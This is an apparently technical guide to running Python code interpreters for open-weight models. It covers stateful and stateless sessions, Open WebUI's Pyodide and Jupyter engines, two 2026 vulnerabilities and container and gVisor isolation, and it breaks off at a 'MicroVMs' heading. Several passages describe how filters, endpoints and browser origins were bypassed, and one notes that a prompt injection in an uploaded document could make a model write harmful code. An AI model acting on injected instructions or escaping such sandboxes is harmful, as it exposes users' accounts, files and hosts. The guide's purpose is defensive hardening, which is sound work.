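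Suppose this happens in the payments example. The file has four rows, with amounts of 120, 80, 80 and 50, and the second 80 is a repeat. The first call works and prints 3. The model then sends its second call:

```python
print(payments["amount"].sum())
```

In a stateful session this prints 250. A stateless tool has already discarded both `payments` and the pandas import, so the model gets an error:

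```
NameError: name 'payments' is not defined
```

The error itself does little harm, but the repair can. The model might load the file again and forget to remove the repeated row:

```python
import pandas as pd
payments = pd.read_csv("payments.csv")
print(payments["amount"].sum())
```

This prints 330 without an error, so the user gets a wrong total. The mistake is easier to make when the first call contains twenty lines of cleaning code instead of one.

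A correct description avoids the surprise, but the model still has to resend its earlier code whenever a step depends on it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports an average code block of 137 tokens for gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems. If ten such steps each build on all the previous ones, a stateful session needs 10 × 137 = 1,370 tokens of code, and a stateless one needs 55 × 137 = 7,535. Real tasks will usually fall in between. The time spent rerunning earlier code often matters more than the extra tokens.

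Stateless execution also has advantages. No stale variable can affect a later result, and each call contains all the code behind its output. It works well enough for a model that learned to use it. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) describes an agent trained with a stateless Python process, limited to 30 seconds and 1 GB of memory per call. Problems arise when a model is told that variables persist between calls but they don't.

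*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) studied this kind of mismatch directly. Each prompt included either the instruction "globals persist; never repaste code" or "state resets; redefine each step", with matching examples. The interpreter kept or cleared state according to its own setting, regardless of the prompt. It returned each `NameError` to the model for repair and gave every result a header stating whether the session persisted. The paper cautions that its comparison of persistent and stateless sessions changes the prompt along with the interpreter, so it can't isolate the effect of persistence.

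Operators can check whether their setup keeps variables between calls by setting `x = 1` in one call and printing `x + 1` in the next. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, uses OpenAI's reference tool. According to vLLM's source code, it tests the tool at startup with a single call that prints a greeting, which a stateless tool would also pass.

The opposite problem can occur in a stateful session. OpenAI advises developers to delete the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer. Python calls are normally in the same channel as the reasoning, so a controller that clears the whole channel also deletes the code that created the variables. When the user asks a follow-up question, the kernel still holds `payments`, but the model can no longer see that the repeated row was removed.

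This weakens an argument in *I-PTC* (2026), which describes another stateful tool for agents. *I-PTC* argues that hidden state is less of a problem for agents than for people using notebooks, because an agent has the full history of its code and output in order. That is true only while the controller keeps the full history. A simple remedy is to start each new question with a list of the surviving variables and how the code created them. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a partial version of this, a Jupyter environment with a tool that summarises recent notebook cells.

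### Demo tools and where they run code

The reference tool runs code in a Docker container that OpenAI calls permissive. OpenAI warns that this could be a problem in cases such as prompt injection, and tells developers to consider their own restrictions for production use. vLLM's gpt-oss guide also says its default tools are for demonstration only.

Operators can also set vLLM or SGLang, another program for running models on servers, to skip the container and run the model's code directly on the host. They do this by changing the environment variable `PYTHON_EXECUTION_BACKEND` to `dangerously_use_uv` in vLLM or `UV` in SGLang. uv is a tool for managing Python packages. The SGLang option comes with the advice to "use with care".

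SGLang's sample commands make this setting easy to switch on by accident. The line is labeled optional but isn't commented out, so anyone who pastes the whole block turns the container off. The line above it stores the access key for a web search service in the same environment. Unless the tool filters its environment variables, the model's code can probably read that key. A machine that runs gpt-oss-120b is also likely to hold other things worth protecting, such as model files and download credentials.

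### What Python adds in mathematics contests

OpenAI tested the models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 2025 contest at three settings for how long the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | 120b, no tools | 120b, with tools | 20b, no tools | 20b, with tools |
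|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4 | 72.9 | 37.1 | 57.5 |
| Medium | 80.0 | 91.6 | 72.1 | 90.4 |
| High | 92.5 | 97.9 | 91.7 | 98.7 |

For the larger model, tools add 22.5 points at low effort but only 5.4 at high effort, partly because a score of 92.5 leaves little room for improvement. Longer reasoning probably also lets the model do some of the arithmetic itself instead of using Python.

NVIDIA reproduced the stateful setup and published the configuration in NVIDIA's *Inference with gpt-oss-120b using stateful Python code execution*. A sandbox runs beside the model and keeps track of sessions in IPython, the interactive version of Python that `ipykernel` uses. NVIDIA allowed up to 100 runs of code per attempt because gpt-oss "generates a lot of code", so the 20-step limit in the minimal interpreter could be too low for this model. Each run had 10 seconds instead of the 120 in OpenAI's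 description, which NVIDIA found made no difference to accuracy. The model attempted each of the 30 problems in each year's contest 16 times at high effort:

| | 2024, with Python | 2024, without | 2025, with Python | 2025, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, average of 16 attempts | 96.46% | 94.79% | 96.67% | 94.17% |
| Correct, majority vote of 16 | 100% | 96.67% | 100% | 100% |
| No answer | 0.42% | 0% | 0.83% | 0% |
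| Average tokens per attempt | 13,306 | 17,091 | 14,463 | 21,070 |

Each contest had 480 attempts, so the model gave 8 more correct answers with Python in 2024 and 12 more in 2025. The 22% and 31% reductions in tokens are more impressive, although they may be slightly overstated if the averages leave out the text that the sandbox returned. NVIDIA compared stateful Python with no Python, so the results don't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from keeping the variables.

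Small differences in such scores also deserve caution. When vLLM's developers repeated the test of gpt-oss-20b at high effort without tools, they got 85.8% on the 2025 contest, 5.9 points below OpenAI's figure. That gap exceeds gpt-oss-120b's gain from tools at high effort. The gains from tools at low and medium effort are too big to dismiss for this reason. Another small open model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), improved from 89.06% to 99.17% with tools.

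Python helps more when a task involves more calculation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, tools raised gpt-oss-120b's score at high effort only from 80.1% to 80.9%. These questions seem to depend more on knowing the right fact or principle, which Python can't supply.

Data analysis has other difficulties that AIME doesn't test. A contest problem is complete and unambiguous, has one correct answer, and comes without a data file. A sales table may contain repeated rows, dates in two formats and a column whose meaning nobody wrote down. The model has to notice these problems and decide how to handle them, and a wrong choice can produce a plausible number. Loading a large file may also take longer than 10 seconds, so NVIDIA's finding about the time limit doesn't apply here.

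*CaveAgent* (2026) includes a test closer to this kind of work. Models had to read, change and keep variables, including pandas tables, and the researchers checked the variables directly instead of relying on what the models wrote. In 40-turn conversations, DeepSeek-V3.2 made no mistakes, but other models became less accurate. Even this test has a known correct state at every step, which an analyst working with an unfamiliar table doesn't have.

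### Python tools in the open models of 2026

Chinese companies led the development of open-weight models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. In November, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by parameter count, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

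On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0% with tools. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists six scores with tools on the exam's text questions, ranging from 37.4% to 55.3%. Tools added 8 to 23 points for these models, compared with 4 for gpt-oss-120b, but some of that gain may come from web search rather than Python.

A persistent Python session remains a common part of training. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* trains models in a stateful sandbox so that they can build on earlier calculations. It also compares gpt-oss-120b and the newer MiniMax-M2.7 as possible teachers, whose solutions other models can learn from. Both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, but gpt-oss used Python on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax on only 66.4%. MiniMax's code blocks were more than twice as long. Frequent short calls are more likely to depend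 on earlier ones, so a stateless tool probably hurts gpt-oss's performance more than MiniMax's.

Moonshot AI used Python for a different purpose with Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. LeMagIT's *LLM : la concurrence chinoise gagne du terrain* describes a training stage in which the model worked on images through an IPython terminal. It could estimate an object's size, for example, by converting the picture to black and white and counting pixels.

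Other developers try to avoid making a model dependent on one particular tool. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with at least two harnesses (the prompts, tools and control loop around a model) for each type of task (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). A model trained this way should handle an unfamiliar tool description better than one trained on a single version.

The harness can matter as much as the model. *JFinBench* (2026) tests models with tools on questions from recent Japanese financial certification exams. Kimi K2.6 scored 74.7 in a small general-purpose harness but only 43.9 in its developer's coding program. Kimi K3.1 Pro varied less, from 84.9 to 92.9, and scored highest in that same program. A score from another setup may be far off, so someone choosing an open model for a local interpreter should test it with the controller and tool description they plan to use.

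## Open WebUI: running the code in the browser or on a Jupyter server

Many people who run open-weight models at home or at work use them through Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface. It has a web page that looks much like ChatGPT and a server program, the backend, which stores the chats and passes messages to a model. Once one person installs it, a family or company can log in through their browsers. So unlike the minimal interpreter, it often has several users, who may not trust each other.

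Open WebUI's *Python Code Execution* describes two features that run Python. A Run button appears on code blocks in the chat, and the Code Interpreter lets the model run code by itself. Each feature can use either of two engines:

- Pyodide, the default, is Python compiled to WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers can execute. The code runs on the user's own computer, inside the browser.
- The Jupyter engine sends the code to a Jupyter server, which an administrator has to set up and connect.

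The Run button and the Code Interpreter have separate settings, so choosing Jupyter for the button doesn't change where the model's own code runs. Every user gets the Run button, even those in groups that aren't allowed to use the Code Interpreter. If the button uses Jupyter, those users can still run Python on the server.

### What each engine offers

| | Pyodide | Jupyter |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 16 listed packages and Python's standard library | whatever the administrator installs |
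| Files attached to the chat | copied to `/mnt/uploads` | not copied |
| Variables after a run | kept until the page reloads | lost |
| Files after a run | kept until the page reloads, or longer with an optional setting | kept on the server's disk |
| Memory and processor time | the user's | the server's |
| Most exposed to harmful code | the user's session and uploaded files | the server, its network and other users' files |

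Pyodide's packages include pandas, matplotlib and scikit-learn, which are enough for most small tables. Packages that depend on native programs or system calls, such as PyTorch and some database drivers, don't work, and the model can't install anything outside Pyodide's list. Pyodide can also crash Microsoft Edge when the browser's enhanced security mode is on. Using another browser is better than turning that mode off, which is one suggested remedy but weakens protection on every other site.

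Before the code runs, Pyodide copies attached files into `/mnt/uploads`, and Open WebUI adds a note about this folder to the model's instructions. Neither happens with Jupyter. If a user attaches a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the code may not be able to open the file until someone puts it on the Jupyter server. For a small table, the model can paste the data into its code instead.

To show a chart, the code has to print the image as encoded text. Open WebUI recognises this text in the output, saves the image as a file and gives the model a short web address instead. This avoids the roughly 10,000 tokens that a pasted image could use. The model can use the address to put the chart in its answer, but it can't tell from the address whether the chart's labels overlap.

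The browser engine only works while the user's browser is connected, because the server has to send the model's code to it. Releasebot's *Open WebUI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's change log, lists a bug from the summer of 2026 in which a routine check broke this connection. Every later run failed with a report that the browser was disconnected.

The choice of engine also determines who has to deal with badly behaved code. An endless loop in Pyodide slows down one person's browser, and the browser prevents the code from reading files elsewhere on the computer. On a Jupyter server, the same loop takes up processing time on a machine that everyone shares. Open WebUI's *Supply Chain and Security Scanners* makes whoever deploys that machine responsible for isolating it.

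### A new kernel for every run

Open WebUI starts a new Jupyter kernel for each run and deletes it when the run ends, so variables are lost between runs, even though keeping them is Jupyter's main attraction for a code interpreter. With Pyodide, it reuses a single worker (a background thread belonging to the web page), so variables and imports survive. Switching from Pyodide to Jupyter therefore provides a more capable Python but loses the persistent session.

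On the Jupyter server, code that uses a table from an earlier run therefore stops with a `NameError`, as it did with gpt-oss's stateless tool.

Terse Systems' *Jupyter with OpenWebUI code interpreter*, a blog post from March 2025, says instead that Open WebUI keeps context between the interpreter's code blocks. In its example, the model loads four purchases into `df`, then uses `df` in a second block without reloading the data. The post gives the correct averages, but this is weak evidence that `df` survived, because the model could have calculated them from the four rows in the conversation. The behaviour may also have changed since then. Open WebUI's *Jupyter Notebook Integration*, a community tutorial first written for version 0.5.16, describes the fresh kernel as intentional and adds that only files on disk survive. The current documentation says the same. Anyone who depends on either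 behaviour should run the two-call test with `x = 1` after each upgrade.

If code in one run replaces a pandas function with a faulty version, starting the next run in a fresh kernel removes the replacement. A fresh kernel also keeps variables from one user's run out of another's.

However, Open WebUI connects to one Jupyter server with one credential for everybody. Unless the operator arranges otherwise, all the kernels run under the same account and can read the same files on disk, including those left by other users' code. If two people both ask the model to save `result.csv`, one may overwrite the other's file. If an earlier run saved a file called `pandas.py` in the working folder, even a fresh kernel may import that file instead of the real library.

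An operator who uses the Jupyter engine for analysis should therefore tell the model, in its system prompt, that each run starts afresh and that it should save cleaned tables to a file. In the tutorial's configuration, these files should go in the `work` folder, the only one Docker keeps when the operator replaces the container. The operator should also tell the model to use a different file name or folder in each chat. This keeps chats from using each other's files by accident, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading other people's files on purpose.

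### CVE-2026-45672: disabled code execution that still ran

Two flaws disclosed in 2026 had little to do with Python or Jupyter themselves. Both have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The first flaw involved `ENABLE_CODE_EXECUTION`, the setting used to turn off code execution. When a user clicks Run with the Jupyter engine selected, the browser sends the code to an endpoint, a backend address for a particular kind of request, and the backend forwards it to Jupyter. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2698* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, the endpoint forwarded the code without checking the setting. Even when the configuration showed that code execution was off, anyone with an ordinary account could send code to the endpoint and have Jupyter run it.

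The entry includes a test of version 0.8.11 from March 25, 2026. With the setting off and a Jupyter server connected, the tester ran code in the Jupyter container and used it to read data from an internal service. Internal services often have weak protection or none, because their operators assume that only trusted programs can connect. The Jupyter container was on the same network as the service, so any user's code could connect to it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45672* (2026) classifies the flaw as incorrect authorization and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

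Version 0.8.12 fixed the flaw. The endpoint now checks the setting before it contacts Jupyter, and refuses the request if code execution is off. The developers added the same restriction to a second path, in the part of the program that retrieves documents.

Even after the fix, users' code can connect to every internal service on the container's network if an administrator turns code execution on. In the tutorial's configuration, Open WebUI and Jupyter share a Docker network and can find each other by name. A database or model server defined in the same file would normally also join that network, so the operator has to isolate it explicitly.

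The tutorial's configuration also publishes Jupyter's port outside Docker and protects it with the token `123456`. The tutorial describes this as a dummy value, but people copy such files unchanged, and on a shared office network anyone who guessed the token could run code without an Open WebUI account. Open WebUI can reach Jupyter through the internal Docker network, and an operator who configures it that way can remove the published port.

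Open WebUI reads many settings, including `ENABLE_CODE_INTERPRETER`, from environment variables only when it first starts with an empty database. After that, the value saved in the database takes precedence by default. Adding `ENABLE_CODE_INTERPRETER=false` to an existing installation and restarting it will therefore probably have no effect, and the operator has to change the setting on the administration page instead.

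### CVE-2026-59214: browser Python with the user's session

The second flaw left the user's Open WebUI account exposed to Python code run by the browser engine, because that code ran as part of the Open WebUI page. The browser's sandbox still protected the files on the user's computer. The browser engine had looked like the safer choice, and release notes from early 2025, reposted in Cloudron's *OpenWebUI*, described it as "running securely within a sandboxed browser environment".

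Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in an address such as `https://chat.example.org`. Code from one origin normally can't read another site's data, but it can make requests to its own site, and the browser attaches the session cookie that shows who is logged in. Open WebUI ran Pyodide in a worker with the page's origin. Pyodide can call the browser's JavaScript functions, so Python in that worker could make the same authenticated requests as the page.

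OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3590* (2026) explains how one user could exploit this against another. The attacker puts code in a chat message and shares the chat. If the victim opens it and clicks Run, the code acts on the server with the victim's permissions. The damage is greatest if the victim is an administrator, because administrators can add plugins, whose Python code runs on the server. Code that started inside a browser could therefore create a plugin and take over the server.

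The entry describes an attack that needs a click and rates its severity at 7.3, lower than the first flaw. But its proposed workaround covers both the Run button and the model's interpreter, which suggests that code the model ran automatically had the same access. If so, a prompt injection in an uploaded document could have led the model to write harmful code that ran without anyone clicking Run. An assessment dated July 9, 2026 in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-59214* (2026), lists no exploitation of the flaw.

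Version 0.10.0, released on June 29, moved Pyodide into a sandboxed frame with an opaque origin, meaning one that doesn't match any other, including Open WebUI's. Requests from the frame to Open WebUI no longer carry the cookie, and the browser blocks them. JavaScript functions called from Python can only affect the frame, so they can't read the login token or change the surrounding page. The fix protects the account, but requests to other websites still work, so code that has loaded a confidential table can try to send it elsewhere.

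The new frame loses its files when the page reloads, because browsers store files by origin and the frame gets a new opaque origin each time. The optional setting `ENABLE_PYODIDE_FILE_PERSISTENCE` restores permanent storage by running Pyodide in the page's own origin again, which also brings back the flaw.

The setting isn't worth the risk for most installations. Without it, variables and files still last between runs while the page stays open, and Open WebUI copies ordinary attachments into the folder again when they are needed. Users mainly lose files that the code created, and they can download those before reloading the page. The setting is less risky for someone who is the only user and never opens other people's chats, but injected text in a document could still be a problem.

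Some operators may have turned on file persistence just to make charts work. After the fix, code that drew charts failed with a syntax error unless the setting was on. The developers corrected this in a later release that summer, but upgrading probably won't have turned the setting off again, so administrators of older installations should check it.

The suggested workaround for people who couldn't upgrade was to disable Pyodide or switch to a server-side engine. Switching protects the user's session but moves the code to a machine that may have access to internal services. On versions older than 0.8.12, switching would also have exposed the installation to the first flaw.

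### Treating the controller and the web page as part of the boundary

The code didn't break out of its sandbox in either case. The first flaw was in the controller that forwarded code to the Jupyter kernel, which ran the code as designed. The second was giving untrusted code the same origin as the page; the browser then applied its usual rules to that code. Better isolation of the Jupyter container would have limited the damage from the first flaw but not from the second.

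Anyone building a chat interface around a kernel should therefore test the controller and the web page as carefully as the container. To test an off switch, the builder can log in as an ordinary user and send a request directly to the endpoint, which may still accept code even when the button is hidden. This test is worth repeating for every route to the kernel, including the model's tool calls and any scheduled tasks. If nobody needs code execution, stopping the Jupyter server is more reliable than any setting, because a stopped server can't accept code.

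The page needs similar care because it displays material that a model or another user wrote. Charts are usually harmless images, but an HTML report can contain JavaScript, which has the same access as the Python in the second flaw if it runs on the page's own origin. A builder can show such reports in a sandboxed frame, as Open WebUI now does with Pyodide. If the reports need permanent storage, a separate domain that holds no login cookies is safer than the main one, but it still needs a way to keep different chats' files apart.

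Both kinds of mistake also appeared in Open WebUI's newer tool for running code. In the summer of 2026, the developers fixed an HTML file preview that could expose the user's session and, for privileged accounts, let code run on the server. The same release fixed a flaw that let users reach the files and tools of terminal connections an administrator had turned off, even though those connections no longer appeared in the interface.

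### Open Terminal and the move away from both engines

Open WebUI now labels both Pyodide and the Jupyter engine "legacy". It keeps them for people who want simple Python in a chat without much setup, and warns that it may deprecate Pyodide in a future release. For larger jobs, it recommends Open Terminal. According to Open WebUI's *Open Terminal*, the tool gives the model a working environment where it can use a command line, install packages, edit files, start web servers and look at the results. Neither legacy engine does these things well. Pyodide can't install packages outside its list, and the Jupyter engine doesn't keep its variables.

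Open Terminal can also restore the persistent kernel. NewReleases' *github open-webui/open-terminal v0.10.0* describes a feature that runs notebooks cell by cell and gives each session its own Jupyter kernel. Files and running processes stay in the workspace between the model's steps.

The disadvantage is that a mistake or a prompt injection can do more harm. In Pyodide, an injected instruction can use only a fixed set of packages inside a browser frame. In Open Terminal, it can use a command line, possibly with internet access and weeks of accumulated files. The possible harm depends mainly on how the operator installs Open Terminal. Open WebUI's *Security Best Practices* recommends running it in a Docker container, with limits on memory and processor time, on a private network that only Open WebUI can reach. Without Docker, the model's commands have all the permissions of the account that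 started Open Terminal.

Some operators also weaken the container by connecting it to the host's Docker control socket so that the model can build and start containers. This effectively gives the model administrator access to the host, because it can start a new container with access to the host's entire disk. Another option lets web page previews share Open WebUI's origin. It's off by default and should normally stay off, since the previewed page is often one the model has just written.

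Open Terminal's multi-user mode gives each person a separate Linux account and home folder, but they all share one container. Setting up the accounts requires elevated privileges inside that container, and Open WebUI warns that any user could obtain them. The mode prevents people from accidentally editing each other's files, but is suitable only for a group whose members trust each other.

For stronger separation, Open WebUI offers Terminals, a program that can start a separate instance for each user. Open WebUI's *Open Terminal & Terminals* says production use requires an enterprise licence. The administrator also has to choose the right scope. Open WebUI's *Orchestration* lists an instance for each user, chat or model, or one for everyone, which would put all the users back in the same workspace.

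Since version 0.11.1, administrators can let users require approval before a model uses a tool, though this doesn't cover scheduled automations or temporary chats. Version 0.13.0, released on November 3, 2026, raised the limit on rounds of tool calls in a single response from 256 to 1,024. Hardly anyone will read a thousand requests carefully, so long tasks depend on the container for protection even when approval is on.

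Open Terminal also needs a better model. Open WebUI warns that small models often fail at long sequences of actions, even if they can make a valid tool call, and recommends a frontier model for complex work. People who self-host to keep their data private may have only a small model, so Pyodide can be more practical for them when working with a small table. With file persistence off, Pyodide also exposes less than a command line on a server.

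The main argument against staying with Pyodide is maintenance. Open WebUI's *Security Policy*, last updated on November 15, 2026, usually excludes flaws found only in legacy parts of the program that have a supported replacement, and the developers concentrate their security work on the replacement. Both of the flaws above got fixes and public advisories, but a similar flaw found only in Pyodide or the Jupyter engine might now get neither, even though Pyodide is still the default.

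## Isolating the kernel from the host computer

Even behind a sound controller and web page, the Jupyter kernel runs whatever code the model writes. How much of the host that code can reach depends on what separates the two, which can be anything from a filter inside Python to a virtual machine:

| Isolation | What the code still shares with the host | What one flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on Python code | the Python process, its user account and the whole operating system | everything that account can reach |
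| Operating-system sandbox | the operating system's core, the user's account and often readable files | the user's files, or the whole host if the flaw is in the Linux kernel |
| Container | the Linux kernel and any folders the operator adds | the whole host |
| gVisor | a small part of the Linux kernel and any added folders | gVisor's own process, which has few permissions |
| MicroVM | the processor and the software that runs the virtual machine | only that machine if the flaw is in its own Linux kernel, otherwise the host |

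This order, from weakest to strongest, is based on how the methods work, with little measurement to support it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

### Filters inside Python

A filter checks the code before or during a run and rejects forbidden imports and functions. It needs no extra software and adds almost no delay.

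The simplest check searches the text of the code. In llm-sandbox, an open-source library that runs model-written code in several kinds of sandbox, the operator lists forbidden modules such as `os`, and the library looks for the usual forms of the import statement. The library's *Security Guide* says this search may miss less direct ways of importing a module. The search may also flag a harmless program that only prints the name of a forbidden function.

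The filter is also only advisory. Huynh (2026) warns in *LLM Sandbox* that `is_safe()` returns a verdict, but `run()` executes the code even if the filter flagged it, so a controller that never calls `is_safe()` gets no protection from the filter.

Lists of forbidden commands or code, called denylists, tend to be incomplete. One study in Rashidi's survey tested 1,709 shell-command denylists from GitHub and found that between 69% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The study didn't cover Python, but anyone writing a Python denylist also has to think of every way to express a forbidden action.

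Even the stricter allowlist in smolagents' restricted executor has failed. OSV's *smolagents has Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in the local_python_executor.py Module* (2026) describes a flaw in version 1.14.0, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that let attackers run any code on the host through allowlisted modules and functions. The library's reference documentation, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, says that the executor is not a security sandbox.

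The underlying problem is introspection, a Python program's ability to inspect itself while it runs. An object has a link to its class, a function has a link to its module's variables, and the record of an error refers to the functions that were running. Debuggers depend on these links. A filter can remove a dangerous function's name, but the function still exists in the process, and code may reach it by following links from a harmless object. Blocking one link leaves many others, and blocking too many breaks ordinary programs.

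Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, described three years of work on pysandbox, a filter for untrusted Python code that needed a new restriction after every bypass. It eventually prohibited basic operations such as deleting an entry from a dictionary, which made it hard to write useful programs. Participants in a security challenge still found two more flaws in less than a day. One flaw let code read files from the disk through a built-in function with no obvious connection to files. Stinner concluded that the whole Python process should run in an external sandbox, because such a filter is only as secure as the entire Python interpreter, whose two main directories alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C.

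Newer versions of Python can run several interpreters in one process. But each additional interpreter contains the full Python runtime and is just as hard to sandbox as the main one, according to a reply in *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, a thread on Python's discussion forum.

A flaw in n8n, a program for automating office tasks, shows how much the container around the code matters. NIST's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* explains that an ordinary user could get past n8n's Python filter and run any code. If n8n ran Python in its "internal" mode, the attacker could take over the whole installation. In "external" mode, which n8n's official Docker image uses, the same code still ran, but in a separate container that limited the damage.

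A filter can still catch honest mistakes early and give the model a clear error message, but it shouldn't be the host's only protection from the code.

### What Linux can restrict from outside

Code can't do much on a computer without the operating system. To open a file, start a program or use the network, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the Linux kernel. Restrictions at this point apply no matter how the Python code is written. Most sandboxes combine four of them:

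- Namespaces create the separate view of files, processes and network that a container has. Code in an empty network namespace can't reach the internet, because there is no connection for it to use.
- Capabilities divide the powers of root, the Linux administrator account, into separate permissions. One allows changes to network settings, for example. A process without a capability can't use that power, even if it runs as root.
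- seccomp filters system calls. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of them, most of which data analysis never needs.
- A non-root user has few powers to begin with. According to iVision, Docker's documentation recommends this first and suggests a user namespace for programs that must run as root. A user namespace makes root inside the container an unprivileged account outside it.

The Linux kernel enforces all four and also handles requests from the untrusted code, so a serious flaw in it can defeat them all at once.

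### Operating-system sandboxes

bubblewrap is a small Linux program that starts another program inside new namespaces. The macOS equivalent, Seatbelt, applies a list of rules about files and network access. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends an open-source tool called sandbox-runtime, which uses whichever of the two is available. It needs no Docker and no disk image, and Anthropic rates its overhead as very low.

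Gradion AI's *ipybox* is a code interpreter with a persistent IPython kernel that can run inside sandbox-runtime. The developer has to switch the sandbox on with `sandbox=True`. Its default rules block internet access and allow writing only to the current folder and the folders that Jupyter and IPython use for their own files. But according to Gradion AI, the code can read every file except `.env`, which often holds access keys.

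That exception is too narrow for a personal computer, where the same account can usually read private documents, SSH keys and the browser's data. Without internet access, the code can't upload these files itself, but anything it prints still goes to the model. An operator can supply a configuration that blocks more folders. Giving the kernel its own IPython settings folder also helps, since other IPython sessions on the same account read the default one.

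*OpenAI4S* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Peking University, unrelated to OpenAI despite the name. The agent keeps Python and R kernels running through long scientific projects and confines them with bubblewrap or Seatbelt. The code can write only to the project's workspace and a private temporary folder, and it has no direct network access. The agent also builds the kernels' environment variables from an allowlist, so the kernels don't inherit access keys from the program that starts them. The code can still read the rest of the disk, though the developers added separate protection for files that contain credentials.

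llm-sandbox can also use bubblewrap, with tighter rules. The code sees only the system folders it needs to run, plus a private workspace. The drawback is that this mode doesn't support interactive sessions. Files last from one run to the next, but variables don't, so an operator who wants a persistent kernel from llm-sandbox has to use a container.

bubblewrap also depends on the host's settings. It needs permission to create namespaces without root, and some Linux distributions restrict this.

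### A container configuration, line by line

Containers use the same Linux features but hide the host's files by default. The code sees only a prepared disk image and any host folders that the operator mounts, meaning makes available inside the container. It can't read private files elsewhere on the host. The operator has to install Docker and maintain the image, but containers slow the code down very little.

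Docker itself adds a risk because its main program normally runs as root, which effectively gives the controller that sends it commands root access to the host. Podman, an alternative that llm-sandbox supports, can run containers without root.

The command below adapts Anthropic's hardened example to a Jupyter kernel:

```bash
docker run --rm -i \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
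  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=500m \
  --env HOME=/tmp \
  --network none \
  --memory 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100 \
  -v /srv/chat-42/input:/data:ro \
  -v /srv/chat-42/output:/output \
  kernel-image python /opt/bridge.py
```

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--rm -i` | deletes the container when it stops, and lets the controller send it input |
| `--user` | runs the code under an unprivileged account |
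| `--cap-drop ALL` | removes every capability |
| `no-new-privileges` | stops a process from gaining powers by starting a program that normally runs as root |
| `--read-only` | prevents changes to the image's files while the container runs |
| `--tmpfs` | provides a temporary folder in memory, which disappears with the container |
| `--env HOME=/tmp` | gives Jupyter a writable place for its connection file and settings |
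| `--network none` | cuts the container off from every other machine, including the host |
| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | set quotas for memory, processor time and number of processes |
| first `-v` | lets the code read this chat's uploads but not change or delete them |
| second `-v` | provides the only host folder in which the code can write |
| last line | names the image and the program to start |

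Anthropic's example uses user ID 1000, which on many Linux desktops is also the owner's ID. By default, Docker doesn't map user IDs in the container to different ones on the host, so code that got out of the container would have the owner's permissions. An unused ID such as 10001 is safer, as long as that user can write to the output folder.

The `noexec` setting stops the code from starting compiled programs in `/tmp`, but it doesn't stop Python scripts, because the interpreter only has to read them. It also prevents Python from loading the compiled parts of packages installed there, so the image should already contain the packages the model's code uses.

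There is no line for seccomp because Docker applies its default filter unless someone turns it off. A custom filter can block more system calls, but the operator has to test it with every library in the image.

With `--network none`, the controller can't reach a Jupyter server in the container through a port, which is why ms-enclave forces the network on. The command avoids this problem with `bridge.py`, a short program that the operator writes. The bridge starts the kernel inside the container, where the five Jupyter channels still work over the container's internal address, and exchanges code and results with the controller through standard input and output. llm-sandbox's interactive sessions also keep an IPython kernel running in a container without extra networking. Since the bridge runs next to the untrusted code, the controller should treat its output as no more reliable than the kernel's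 own messages.

llm-sandbox's published examples are looser than this command. They disable the network, limit memory and processes, and set `no-new-privileges`. They don't remove capabilities or choose a user, so the code runs as whatever account the image specifies. In the official Python images, that is root.

ms-enclave's notebook mode has a limit that looks like a safety measure but isn't one. It offers the model only a tool for running notebook code and ignores any shell or file tools in the configuration. Python can run shell commands and edit files by itself, so the code loses nothing.

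Reusing containers can also weaken isolation. llm-sandbox can keep a pool of started containers for reuse. According to its documentation, this can make execution up to ten times faster. In the sample configuration, one container can serve 100 sessions before the pool replaces it. Files or background processes from one session might remain in the next, so people who don't trust each other should have separate pools or a new container for each session.

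### gVisor: a substitute for the Linux kernel

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, reimplements much of the Linux kernel as an ordinary program. When code in a container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and usually handles it without involving the real Linux kernel. To attack the host, the code would first need a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only gVisor's limited access to the real one.

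With Docker, the operator installs gVisor's `runsc` program and adds `--runtime=runsc` to the command above. In *Setting Up a Secure Python Sandbox for LLM Agents*, the German consultancy dida describes its similar setup, which runs a Jupyter kernel under gVisor and uses a small web service to pass it the agent's code.

The cost depends on what the code does. Anthropic's documentation gives these figures:

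| Work | Slowdown under gVisor |
|---|---|
| Pure calculation | about none |
| Simple system calls | about 2 times |
| Opening and closing many files | up to 10 to 200 times |

Adding up a column in pandas should therefore take about as long as before. Importing pandas will probably take noticeably longer, because Python has to open hundreds of files. This delay occurs once per session in a persistent kernel but in every run of a stateless interpreter.

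gVisor doesn't correct an operator's mistakes about access. If the operator mounts a folder as writable, the code can still delete everything in it.

### MicroVMs

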